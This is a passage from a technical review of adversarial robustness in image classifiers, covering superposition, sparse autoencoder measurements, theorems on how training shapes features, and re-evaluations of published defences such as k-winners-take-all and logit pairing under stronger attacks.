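This attack also changes the evidence for a third class if that class's direction overlaps with the difference between the other two classes' directions. The attacker may therefore reduce the evidence for one unrelated class and increase it for another, which would look arbitrary to anyone who couldn't see the directions.

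Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the attacks that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula is the gradient of the target's lead and PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree in a linear network whether or not its directions overlap.

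Varying the compression is a better test. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

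Part of this fall comes from the number of classes rather than from overlap, because the leading class has a smaller lead when there are more classes. Even without compression, going from two classes to five lowers accuracy by almost seven points. But the number of classes can't explain most of the fall, since accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

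The same experiments may explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks with the same overlaps have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how the pieces of evidence occurred together in the training data. When the pieces were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the pieces came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

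This is good evidence that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, which is all that Stevinson and colleagues claim. It doesn't show that superposition is necessary. Their task contains no non-robust features, so removing the overlap leaves the attacker nothing to exploit. Real images may contain such features, and giving each one its own dimension wouldn't make it harder for an attacker to reverse.

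### Image classifiers with little overlap

To test this on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared how far it pushed the image towards each class in pixel space with the pattern predicted from the class directions. They left out the original and target classes because those are bound to match. The table gives the networks' accuracy and the correlation between the two patterns, for attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The last row is the accuracy under attack divided by the clean accuracy.

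| Width of the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation with predicted pattern | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |
| Share of accuracy that survives | 20% | 16% | 15% | 15% |

The predicted pattern is strong when the layer is narrow and almost disappears when the layer has one dimension per class. The strong correlation at width 2 is also partly due to the width itself. All ten class scores depend on only two numbers at that width, so an attack that raises one score necessarily changes most of the others in a fixed proportion.

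The widest networks remain just as easy to attack. Average overlap between the class directions falls to a fifth of its highest value, but at a quarter of the usual attack budget, accuracy under attack rises by only 2.3 points and the share of clean accuracy that survives falls. Stevinson and colleagues use these accuracy figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images rises with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack stays flat. But the same figures show that this overlap isn't the main reason these networks fail.

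There are two possible replies. Accuracy under attack is so low at every width that a smaller attack budget might reveal a difference between widths. The experiment also changes the overlap only at the last layer, so features may still interfere in the twelve layers before it.

The pattern also appears without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the activations varied along fewer directions and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerability. However, the correlation shows only what form the attacks take. In the experiment with narrow layers, it changed greatly while accuracy under attack hardly changed.

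### Indirect measurements in ResNet-18

Nobody has yet directly set the level of superposition throughout a full-size network and measured the effect on robustness. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to do this. They instead fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of four ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one normally and three adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since activations with more overlapping features should be harder for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct.

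Reconstruction loss is only a proxy for overlap between features, and it could fall for another reason. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of one, but a network that ignores fine detail may have activations that vary along fewer directions. A dictionary would reconstruct those activations more easily even if the features had never overlapped.

They also counted the active dictionary entries on clean and attacked images:

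| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Layer 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Layer 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Layer 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Layer 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD images activate about 2.8 times as many entries at layer 4 as clean images do, as expected if attackers combine many features that rarely occur together. But an autoencoder trained on clean activations may need more entries to describe any unusual activation. Comparing PGD with random perturbations that change the layer's activations by the same amount would help distinguish these explanations. FGSM barely changes the count at layer 4, so an attack doesn't have to activate many extra entries there.

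A different measure gives mixed results. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) counts "effective features" by how evenly a sparse autoencoder's total activity is spread over its entries. Four equally active entries count as 4, but if one accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, they count as about 2.6. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

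If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower the number of features everywhere. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered the number by up to half in the early layers but raised it up to fourfold in the late ones. In smaller networks, the number rose by up to 100% on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while a network without spare capacity has to drop some.

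The two sets of results may be compatible. ImageNet is a hard task for a ResNet-18, so Bereska and colleagues' explanation would also predict fewer features there. But neither proxy measures the overlap between directions. A network could gain features and still become harder to attack if the directions of the important ones overlapped little.

### Does this favour feature-level defences?

Even if interference causes vulnerability, a defence doesn't necessarily have to act on the representation directly. Adversarial training is the intervention that researchers have shown to reduce superposition while improving robustness. It acts through the loss, and the network learns a representation with less interference as a result.

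Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, explains how this might happen. In the same toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, adversarial training made the network drop more features than ordinary training did. Elimadi then made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the ordinarily trained model kept all 100.

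The result follows partly from how the data were constructed. The attack budget, 10% of the average input length, is about 1, while a weak feature is never larger than 0.2. An attacker can therefore overwrite any weak feature completely, so storing it brings no benefit under attack. Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training had consistently dropped more features. Still, the experiment shows how the arguments from fragile features and from interference could fit together. Adversarial training may drop features because they are fragile, and interference may fall simply because fewer features are left to store. Lower superposition would then be partly a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

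The bound on total overlap limits what a feature-level defence can do. If a layer represents *d* features as unit-length directions in *m* dimensions, no rearrangement of those directions can bring the total below *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. A defender therefore has to widen the layer, drop some features or choose which ones to protect. Widening the layer changes the architecture but doesn't target particular features, so it isn't a feature-level defence. Dropping useful features will probably reduce clean accuracy.

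Protecting a few features looks more promising. In the example with 100 features, giving one feature its own dimension removes all interference with that feature and leaves the other 99 to share 19 dimensions. An attacker could then move the readout of each of those 99 by about 2.28*e*, only slightly more than the original 2.24*e*. If ten features each had their own dimension, the figure for the other 90 would rise to 3*e*. This would be a feature-level defence, because the defender has to choose which features to protect.

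Stevinson and colleagues tried something similar in their synthetic task by keeping one class's direction orthogonal to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for the protected class. In a deep network, the defender would first have to find the important features. Those features would also have to be robust in themselves, since giving a feature its own dimension protects it only from interference.

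### Narrow layers and sparse dictionaries

A narrow layer and a sparse dictionary both restrict how a network represents information, but they affect interference differently. A narrow layer limits the number of dimensions. Fitting the 100 features into 10 dimensions instead of 20 raises an attacker's influence on a readout from 2.24*e* to 3.16*e*. A sparse dictionary limits how many entries are active at once, but it can have more entries than the layer has dimensions. With at least 100 entries, each feature could have its own, and setting small entries to zero would remove weak interference before it reaches later layers.

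This works only if the dictionary recovers the right features. Even then, the encoder computes each entry from the original layer, where an attacker can still use the overlap to push entries over their thresholds. The decoder also maps the entries back into the original 20 dimensions, so the later layers still take their input from overlapping directions. Guarantees of recovery generally assume that few features are active, and an attack that slightly changes all 100 breaks that assumption.

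Stevinson and colleagues inserted ready-made sparse autoencoders into a CLIP vision transformer, one layer at a time. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 49,152 entries for a layer with 768 dimensions. They used images that the original model classified correctly when clean but misclassified under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.02, about 5/255.

| Layer with the autoencoder | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
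| Accuracy on clean images | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

In the three earlier layers, the autoencoders preserved almost everything, including the attack. At layer 11, the autoencoder recovered 11% of the attacked images but lost 14% of the clean ones. Stevinson and colleagues were checking that the autoencoders reproduced the model faithfully, not proposing a defence, so an autoencoder trained to resist attacks might do better. However, the attacks targeted the model without the autoencoder, which made them easier to resist than adaptive attacks would be.

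## What theorems say about training and learned features

Fragile patterns in the data and interference between features can both make a network easy to attack, but neither explains why ordinary training produces a fragile network when a robust one would fit the same data equally well. Several theorems address this question for networks simple enough to analyse. They show which features the neurons learn under gradient descent, which lowers the loss through repeated small weight changes, and how a different loss or different labels would change those features.

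### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, assume that each input combines a few features from a long list:

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns of *M* are *d* directions, one per feature, at right angles to one another. The entries of *z* give the strength of each feature, and only about *k* of the *d* entries are nonzero. The last term is noise. The correct label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of *z*, with weights *w*\* of roughly equal size. Because the feature directions don't overlap in the data, superposition can't be the source of any fragility that training produces.

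The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Its weights start at random. A neuron that happens to be slightly better aligned with one feature than with the others grows towards that feature during training. Ignoring constants, a typical successful neuron ends up with the weights

$$w_j \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} w^*_i M_i$$

The first term is a pure feature. The sum adds a tiny amount of every other feature, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture.

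An example shows why the mixture is harmless on clean data but not under attack. Suppose there are a million features, of which 400 are active in any input, each with a strength of +0.05 or −0.05. The label is the sign of the sum of these strengths, which typically has a magnitude of about 1. The network has one neuron per feature, and each neuron also contains 0.0004 of every other feature. A neuron passes its input on if the input's magnitude exceeds 0.025, and the network adds up the neurons' outputs.

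On a clean input whose features sum to 1, the mixture adds 0.0004 to each neuron. Over the 400 active neurons, this adds 0.16 to the score, raising it from 1 to 1.16. The addition always has the same sign as the correct label, so it never causes a mistake.

Now let an attacker change the input by an ℓ2 length of 0.02, or 2% of the input's own length. The attacker lowers every one of the million features by 0.00002. No single feature changes noticeably, but the mixture in each neuron adds up all the changes:

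$$0.0004 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00002 = 0.008$$

Each of the 400 active neurons falls by 0.008, so the score falls by 3.2, from 1.16 to about −2. If the neurons contained no mixture, the best attack of the same length would lower each of the 400 active features by 0.001, and the score would fall by only 0.4. The attack reverses the answer on about 99% of inputs with the mixture and about 30% without it.

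Silencing weak neurons doesn't stop this attack. The inactive neurons receive only 0.008, so the threshold already silences them. A *k*-winners-take-all rule that kept the 400 largest activations would keep the same 400 active neurons, and the attack does its damage through them.

### Where the mixture comes from and what removes it

Gradient descent moves each neuron's weights in directions that correlate with the label. The weighted sum of all the features is one such direction, because the label is the sign of that sum, so each step adds a little of it to every neuron. This happens even when noise would make the direction useless as a classifier on its own, because gradient descent depends only on whether a small step lowers the loss.

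Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, as *d* grows, clean accuracy approaches 100% but accuracy under attack approaches 0%, even with unlimited training examples and extremely long training. The same attack direction works on every network trained this way, regardless of its random starting weights, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks.

Clean inputs barely activate the mixture, so removing it does little to lower the loss in ordinary training. Attacked inputs activate it strongly, so adversarial training can lower its loss by removing it from the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that training on one-step gradient attacks is enough to make the network robust to every input change of the same length, including those the attack would never find. The total change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their size. In this model, adversarial training purifies the features the network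 already has, without learning new ones or discarding old ones.

A feature-level defence could also work here if the defender knew about the mixture. In the example with a million features, removing one direction from the input, the sum of all the features, would cancel the attack almost completely and barely affect clean inputs. Further ordinary training might undo a one-off repair of the weights, because even neurons that start as pure features accumulate the mixture.

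### Measurements in AlexNet and ResNet-34

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, AlexNet and ResNet-34. They used the absolute value of the cosine similarity to compare each neuron's weights at three stages: at random initialisation, after ordinary training, and after adversarial training that started from the ordinarily trained weights.

For most neurons, the trained weights had little similarity to the random starting weights, but the weights from ordinary and adversarial training were very similar. Most pairs of different neurons had little similarity. Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.2 as an example of low similarity and 0.8 as an example of high similarity.

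In ResNet-34, they studied one layer at a time. They trained the whole network adversarially, froze every layer before the chosen one, and reset the rest to random weights. They then trained the reset layers on clean images and afterwards on attacked ones. After the clean stage, clean accuracy was over 80% and robust accuracy was 0%. After the adversarial stage, clean accuracy was over 65% and robust accuracy was over 42%. Although the frozen layers came from a robust network, they gave no protection when the later layers had only ordinary training. A defence that repairs one layer could fail in the same way if the layers after it are trained only on clean images.

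The similarity measurements are weaker evidence than the theorem. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, which isn't a tiny change. The adversarial stage also started from the ordinary weights and stopped once accuracy matched that of the original robust network, which makes a small change more likely. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped early because neurons can swap roles during long training, which would make the comparison meaningless. The starting point made little difference to final accuracy. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, adversarial training reached 46.0% from ordinary weights and 45.7% from random ones.

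They also tested how many features it takes to rebuild an image or an attack. Rebuilding an image took fewer features from an adversarially trained network than from an ordinary one. In AlexNet, a good reconstruction used about 4% of the robust features on average. Rebuilding an attack took more of these features when the attack targeted an ordinary network than when it targeted a robust one, as one would expect if ordinary training leaves dense mixtures behind.

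### Why simpler models fail

A linear classifier for the same task adds up all one million features and has no thresholds. The attack that lowered the network's score by 3.2 would lower the linear classifier's score by 20. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version of this for three kinds of simple model: linear classifiers, polynomials of fixed degree, and the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network whose hidden features stay at their random starting values. All three do no better than guessing under ℓ∞ changes of 1/*k*¹⁰⁰, even when a linear classifier is perfect on clean data. An adversarially trained two-layer network withstands much larger changes, of about 1/*k*^1.76.

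The simple models can't set weak signals to zero while passing strong ones on. Thresholds alone aren't enough, because the ordinary network in the example had them and still failed. In this model, robustness requires both an architecture that can zero out weak signals and training that produces features pure enough for the thresholds to work.

### When the data contain fragile features

Every feature in the sparse model is robust on its own, and the fragility comes from how training combines them. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) instead assume that the data contain fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues argued. Each image consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, and many more contain a weak, fragile one.

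Ordinary training can favour the fragile feature because of how the neurons respond. Li and Li use an activation function that grows with the cube of its input near zero. Early in training, the gradient towards a feature is then proportional to the sum of the cubes of its strengths across patches. Suppose the robust feature appears in one patch with strength 1 and the fragile one in 10,000 patches with strength 0.1. The sums are 1 and 10, so the network learns the fragile feature faster. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can delete the fragile feature from every patch and insert another class's fragile feature, but can reduce the robust feature only to 0.9.

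Li and Li prove that ordinary training of a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the fragile features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones. Purification differs in that the network keeps the same features. Li and Li's result is closer to what Elimadi observed in toy models, where adversarial training dropped the weak features completely, though Elimadi only hypothesises a mechanism and does not prove it. The effect of adversarial training on a network's features may therefore depend on the data.

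### Feature averaging

Labels can also affect which features a network learns. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) showed that labels and data can lead gradient descent to a fragile solution. It proves that two-layer networks become fragile when the training points are almost at right angles to one another, although robust networks exist for the same points. *Feature Averaging*, a later paper by Li and colleagues, identifies what the neurons learn in a similar setting.

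The data form *k* clusters. The cluster centres *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ are at right angles to each other, and each has length √*d*, where *d* is the number of input values. An input is a randomly chosen centre plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every value. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and training uses the class labels but not the cluster identities. Half of the network's neurons raise the score for the positive class and half lower it.

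Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small random weights makes every positive neuron point towards the average of the positive centres, and every negative neuron towards the average of the negative ones. Up to a constant factor, the network becomes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j^{\top}x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j^{\top}x\Big)$$

where *J*₊ and *J*₋ are the clusters in each class. This network classifies almost every clean input correctly, so the label gives it no reason to tell the clusters within a class apart.

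Take *d* = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and ten clusters, five per class. Each centre has length √3,072, or about 55.4. At a positive centre, the positive sum is 3,072 and the negative sum is 0, so the score is 3,072. The attacker can lower the score fastest by moving away from all five positive centres and towards all five negative ones at once. The gradient in that direction has length √(10 × 3,072), or about 175.3, so the score reaches zero after a change of length

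$$\frac{3072}{175.3} = \sqrt{\frac{3072}{10}} \approx 17.5$$

The noise in an ordinary input has a length of about 55.4, more than three times that of this attack, but it rarely causes a mistake because its direction is random.

A network is much harder to fool if it has a separate neuron for each centre and outputs the class of its most active neuron. The attacker has to move the input until it is as close to a centre of the other class as to its own. Two centres are √(2 × 3,072), or about 78.4, apart, so the midpoint is about 39.2 from each.

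### Labels for each cluster

Gradient descent can find this better solution if the labels identify the cluster instead of only the class. Li and colleagues prove that a network trained to tell all *k* clusters apart learns one cluster centre per neuron. Merging its outputs into two classes then gives a classifier that withstands changes of size proportional to √*d*. No classifier can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the centres are only √(2*d*) apart.

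The proof guarantees robustness only up to √*d*/10, which is about 5.5 in the example, well below the 17.5 that fools the averaging network. The guarantee exceeds the averaging network's limit only when there are more than 100 clusters. The theorem also assumes that *d* is at least proportional to *k*¹⁰, which is 10 billion for ten clusters. The figures of 17.5 and 39.2 therefore illustrate the geometry and are not proven limits for trained networks of this size.

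Finer labels don't guarantee separate features. As a counterexample, Li and colleagues construct a network in which each cluster's neuron sums all the cluster centres in its class, counting its own centre twice. The correct neuron still has the highest output on clean inputs, so the network classifies the cluster correctly and its loss is almost zero. But because all the neurons in a class share the sum of its centres, an attacker can lower all their outputs with one change to the input. The table gives the length of the change that moves a noise-free input from a cluster centre to the boundary between the classes, with 3,072 input values and half the clusters in each class.

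| Network | 10 clusters | 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Averages each class | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| Names each cluster but shares features | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Has a separate feature for each cluster | 39.2 | 39.2 |

The networks in the last two rows both fit the finer labels. Gradient descent from small weights happens to lead to the robust one.

### Tests of finer labels on images

Li and colleagues first checked what neurons learn using a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network and used the average activations for each class as the cluster centres. With two labels, each covering five of the original classes, each new neuron aligned about equally with all five centres under its label. With ten labels, each neuron aligned mainly with one centre. The result concerns only the last layers, because the rest of the network had already learned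 from ten labels. They found the same pattern with image representations from CLIP, which roughly form clusters at right angles.

They then trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, using either two labels or ten, and merged the ten outputs into two for testing. The task was to separate odd from even digits on MNIST and five classes from the other five on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the networks trained with ten labels were more accurate under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ PGD attacks.

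This supports the theory, but ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are also trained with ten labels, and they fail almost completely under attack. The tests are not directly comparable, because deciding between two groups is easier than naming one of ten classes. Still, ten labels are clearly too coarse to make an ordinary classifier robust. Labels for parts of objects might help more, but someone would have to supply them.

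Labels can also help by being less certain, as in the theorem on adversarial distillation by Lee and Chung. On an unlearnable image, a completely uncertain teacher gives each of the two classes a probability of one half. If *f* is the student's score for the correct class, the loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-f}) + \tfrac12\log(1+e^{f})$$

This loss is lowest at *f* = 0, which the student can reach without memorising anything. With a plain label, the loss would keep falling as *f* grew.

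### Choosing which directions to defend

Adversarial training doesn't have to protect every direction equally. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, study a linear classifier whose defender decides how strongly to protect each direction of the input. Leaving out a scaling factor, training minimises

$$\sum_i g\big(y_i\,\theta^{\top}x_i - \varepsilon\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma_\delta\,\theta}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

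where *θ* is the list of weights, *g* is a loss that falls as its argument grows, and *λ* sets an ordinary penalty on large weights. The square root measures how much damage the training attack can do, and the defence matrix *Σ*_δ determines which directions that attack uses most.

Suppose the classifier has two weights, 3 and 4. If both directions have a protection entry of 1, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, each multiplied by its entry, is 5. If the defender moves most of the protection to the second direction, with entries of 0.2 and 1.8, the square root rises to 5.53. With the entries reversed, it falls to 4.40. Training therefore penalises a weight more in a well-protected direction. The method is loss-based, since the finished classifier is still a weighted sum, but it lets the defender target particular directions.

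Tanner and colleagues let the number of inputs and training examples grow together in a fixed ratio and derive exact formulas for the errors. When the labels contain no noise, the clean error is the angle between the learned and true weights divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 18 degrees gives an error of 10%. The boundary error, defined as in TRADES, also depends on how strongly the attacker can act along the learned weights.

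When data are plentiful, adversarial training makes almost no difference unless the feature directions differ in their properties. When two blocks of features are equally useful but one is more robust, protecting the fragile block more strongly lowers the boundary error but raises the clean error, so their sum can rise or fall. Protecting all directions equally works well because it already affects the fragile features most.

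If an attacker can change only directions that carry no information about the label, the defender can train the classifier to ignore them without losing accuracy. Tanner and colleagues found that strong enough training against such attacks brings the boundary error to zero. If the attacked directions do carry information about the label, robustness trades off against accuracy, and the defender has to look for the best training strength.

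Experiments on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, showed similar behaviour. A defence matrix that protected every direction equally worked well on both datasets, as did one that gave more protection to directions in which the images vary less. This suggests that a defender could use a simple statistic of the data to choose which directions to protect, at least for simple classifiers.

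### What decides which features form

In these theorems, the objective, the labels and gradient descent together determine which features a network learns. In the sparse model, changing the objective removes the dense mixture even though the data, labels and architecture stay the same. In the cluster model, finer labels turn averaged features into separate ones, even though training never uses attacked inputs. The counterexample with shared features fits those finer labels almost perfectly, so neither the labels nor a low loss rules it out, but gradient descent from small weights does.

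They do so only for particular kinds of data. Allen-Zhu and Li note that on some simple mixtures of Gaussian clusters, ordinary training already produces a network that is as robust as possible. Small changes to the setting may matter too. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2025 paper, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. GMMs are Gaussian mixture models, which are much like the data behind feature averaging, so the title suggests the opposite result for a closely related problem.

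The assumptions differ between the models in ways that affect what each can explain:

| Work | Data | Model | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Sparse sums of orthogonal features | Two-layer ReLU network | Output weights and the growth of the thresholds |
| Li and Li | Patches with strong or weak orthogonal features | Two-layer convolutional network | Output weights and a one-step training attack |
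| Li and colleagues | Clusters with orthogonal centres | Two-layer ReLU network | Output weights and very small starting weights |
| Lee and Chung | Patches with learnable or unlearnable orthogonal features | Two-layer network with a cubic activation | The student's inability to represent one feature |
| Tanner and colleagues | Gaussian inputs in blocks | Linear classifier | The protection given to each direction |

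Assuming that features are orthogonal makes the proofs manageable but excludes superposition, so these models can't show how training would divide dimensions among a larger number of features. Small starting weights also matter because they let the data shape the neurons from the beginning, whereas a network that starts with large weights may stay close to its random initial features.

Work from 2026 mostly extends the theory for fixed features. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that adversarial training of a linear classifier tends towards the direction with the largest margin under attack. An earlier proof required steps that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models that infer a classifier from examples in their input.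 It proves that, under certain conditions, training only the last layer on the worst-case loss approaches the best possible robust accuracy. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies the exact course of training, whereas Tanner and colleagues described its end point.

These results describe the effect of the objective more precisely, but they are for linear classifiers, which have no hidden features to purify or separate. The theorems that do track how hidden features change cover only two-layer networks. In a deeper network, a layer's inputs change while the layers before it are still learning, so the features it should separate don't stay fixed long enough for the same proofs to apply.

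## Which defences survived stronger attacks

The history of published defences is more direct evidence of what works in practice than theorems about two-layer networks, which can't settle the question. Other researchers have attacked many of these defences with full knowledge of how they work and compared the results with the accuracy the designers reported.

### What re-testing found

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed without proof to resist a white-box attacker. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and reported the result for every one. Croce and Hein found that accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 percentage points below the reported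 figure for 13 of the 49 networks without random components, and more than 30 points below it for eight.

Of the 22 defences in the studies by Athalye and Tramèr, two are clearly feature-level (stochastic activation pruning and *k*-winners-take-all) and four are clearly loss-based. Most of the other 16 alter the image before classification, check for signs of an attack or combine several networks.

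Two studies tested logit pairing, a loss-based defence. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network released by the method's designers. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also tested two variants that need less computation and no attacked images. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the class scores of randomly paired images, and logit squeezing penalises large class scores.

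| Defence | Family | Test set and ℓ∞ budget | Claimed | Re-measured | Source of re-measured figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | Feature | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| *k*-winners-take-all | Feature | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 13.1% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| *k*-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Feature and loss | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
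| Clean logit pairing | Loss | MNIST, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Logit squeezing | Loss | MNIST, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Loss | ImageNet, 16/255, targeted | 27.9% | 0.6% | Engstrom and colleagues |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | Loss | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.4% | 0.00% | Croce and Hein |
| Ensemble diversity penalty | Loss | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
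| Prototype conformity loss | Loss | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.32% | 0.28% | Croce and Hein |
| Plain adversarial training | Loss | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.04% | Croce and Hein |
| TRADES | Loss | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 56.43% | 53.08% | Croce and Hein |

Athalye and colleagues give no original figure for activation pruning. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks, so their "claimed" figures are accuracies under PGD with its usual settings. A budget of 0.031 is almost the same as 8/255.

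Some feature-level and some loss-based defences fell to zero accuracy, or close to it, under stronger attacks. The two that lost only about three points, plain adversarial training and TRADES, both train on strong attacks.

### Why selecting activations failed

The original evaluation of stochastic activation pruning used a single gradient step, although the defence's gradient changes from run to run. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs, accuracy fell to 9% at half the usual perturbation budget and to 0% at the full one. Because an attack on a randomised network might succeed by chance, they also counted an image as misclassified only if the network got it wrong all ten times, and accuracy was still below 10%.

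PGD works poorly against *k*-winners-take-all because the network's output changes in jumps. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the correct class's lead over its closest rival as they moved an image slightly in a random direction. Within a change of 0.1%, the lead stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, and stayed constant again. The gradient describes only the level stretch around the current image, not the next jump, so PGD found adversarial examples more or less by chance. Measuring the slope over a wider neighbourhood gave the attack a usable direction.

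AutoAttack's four attacks together lowered the accuracy of a *k*-winners-take-all network to 18.50%, from the 52.4% its designers had reported. One of the four, FAB, didn't fool the network on any image it had classified correctly. Square Attack, the only one that doesn't use gradients, lowered accuracy to 20.44% by itself, further than any of the other three. When a gradient-free attack does better than gradient-based ones, it is a standard warning sign of gradient masking.

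### Why new losses failed

Changing the loss doesn't alter the deployed network's operations, so it can't introduce rounding or random deletion. It can still make the loss surface hard for gradient attacks to search. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that all three kinds of logit pairing could produce many local peaks. An attack that climbs the nearest peak stops there and may miss a higher one elsewhere in the perturbation ball. When the attack took more and larger steps, the logit-squeezing network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 70.6% to 39.0%. Restarting the attack from 10,000 random points lowered it to 5.0%. The same search lowered the accuracy of a network with plain adversarial training only from 95.2% to 88.0%.

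Adversarial logit pairing had mixed results. On MNIST, networks trained on half clean and half attacked images kept 89.9% accuracy with pairing and 88.2% without it. When all the training images were attacked, pairing lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, pairing raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training by 0.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether even the gains reflected real robustness.

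The ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked had almost no robustness. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly, and a longer search reduced it to 0.6%. They point out that its training departed from the min-max objective in two ways. The classification part of the loss used only clean images, and the training attacks aimed for a particular wrong class instead of the highest loss. The designers replied that their published figure of 27.9% came from other, unreleased networks, so the two figures may not describe the same network.

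The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss replaces cross-entropy with a loss that assigns each class a fixed point in feature space and trains the network to place images near their class's point. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest class score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. This gap removes the cross-entropy gradient, just as multiplying all the scores by a large constant does. Rescaling the scores only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%, so scale wasn't the only problem. An attack that directly used the distances to the class points lowered accuracy below 0.5%.

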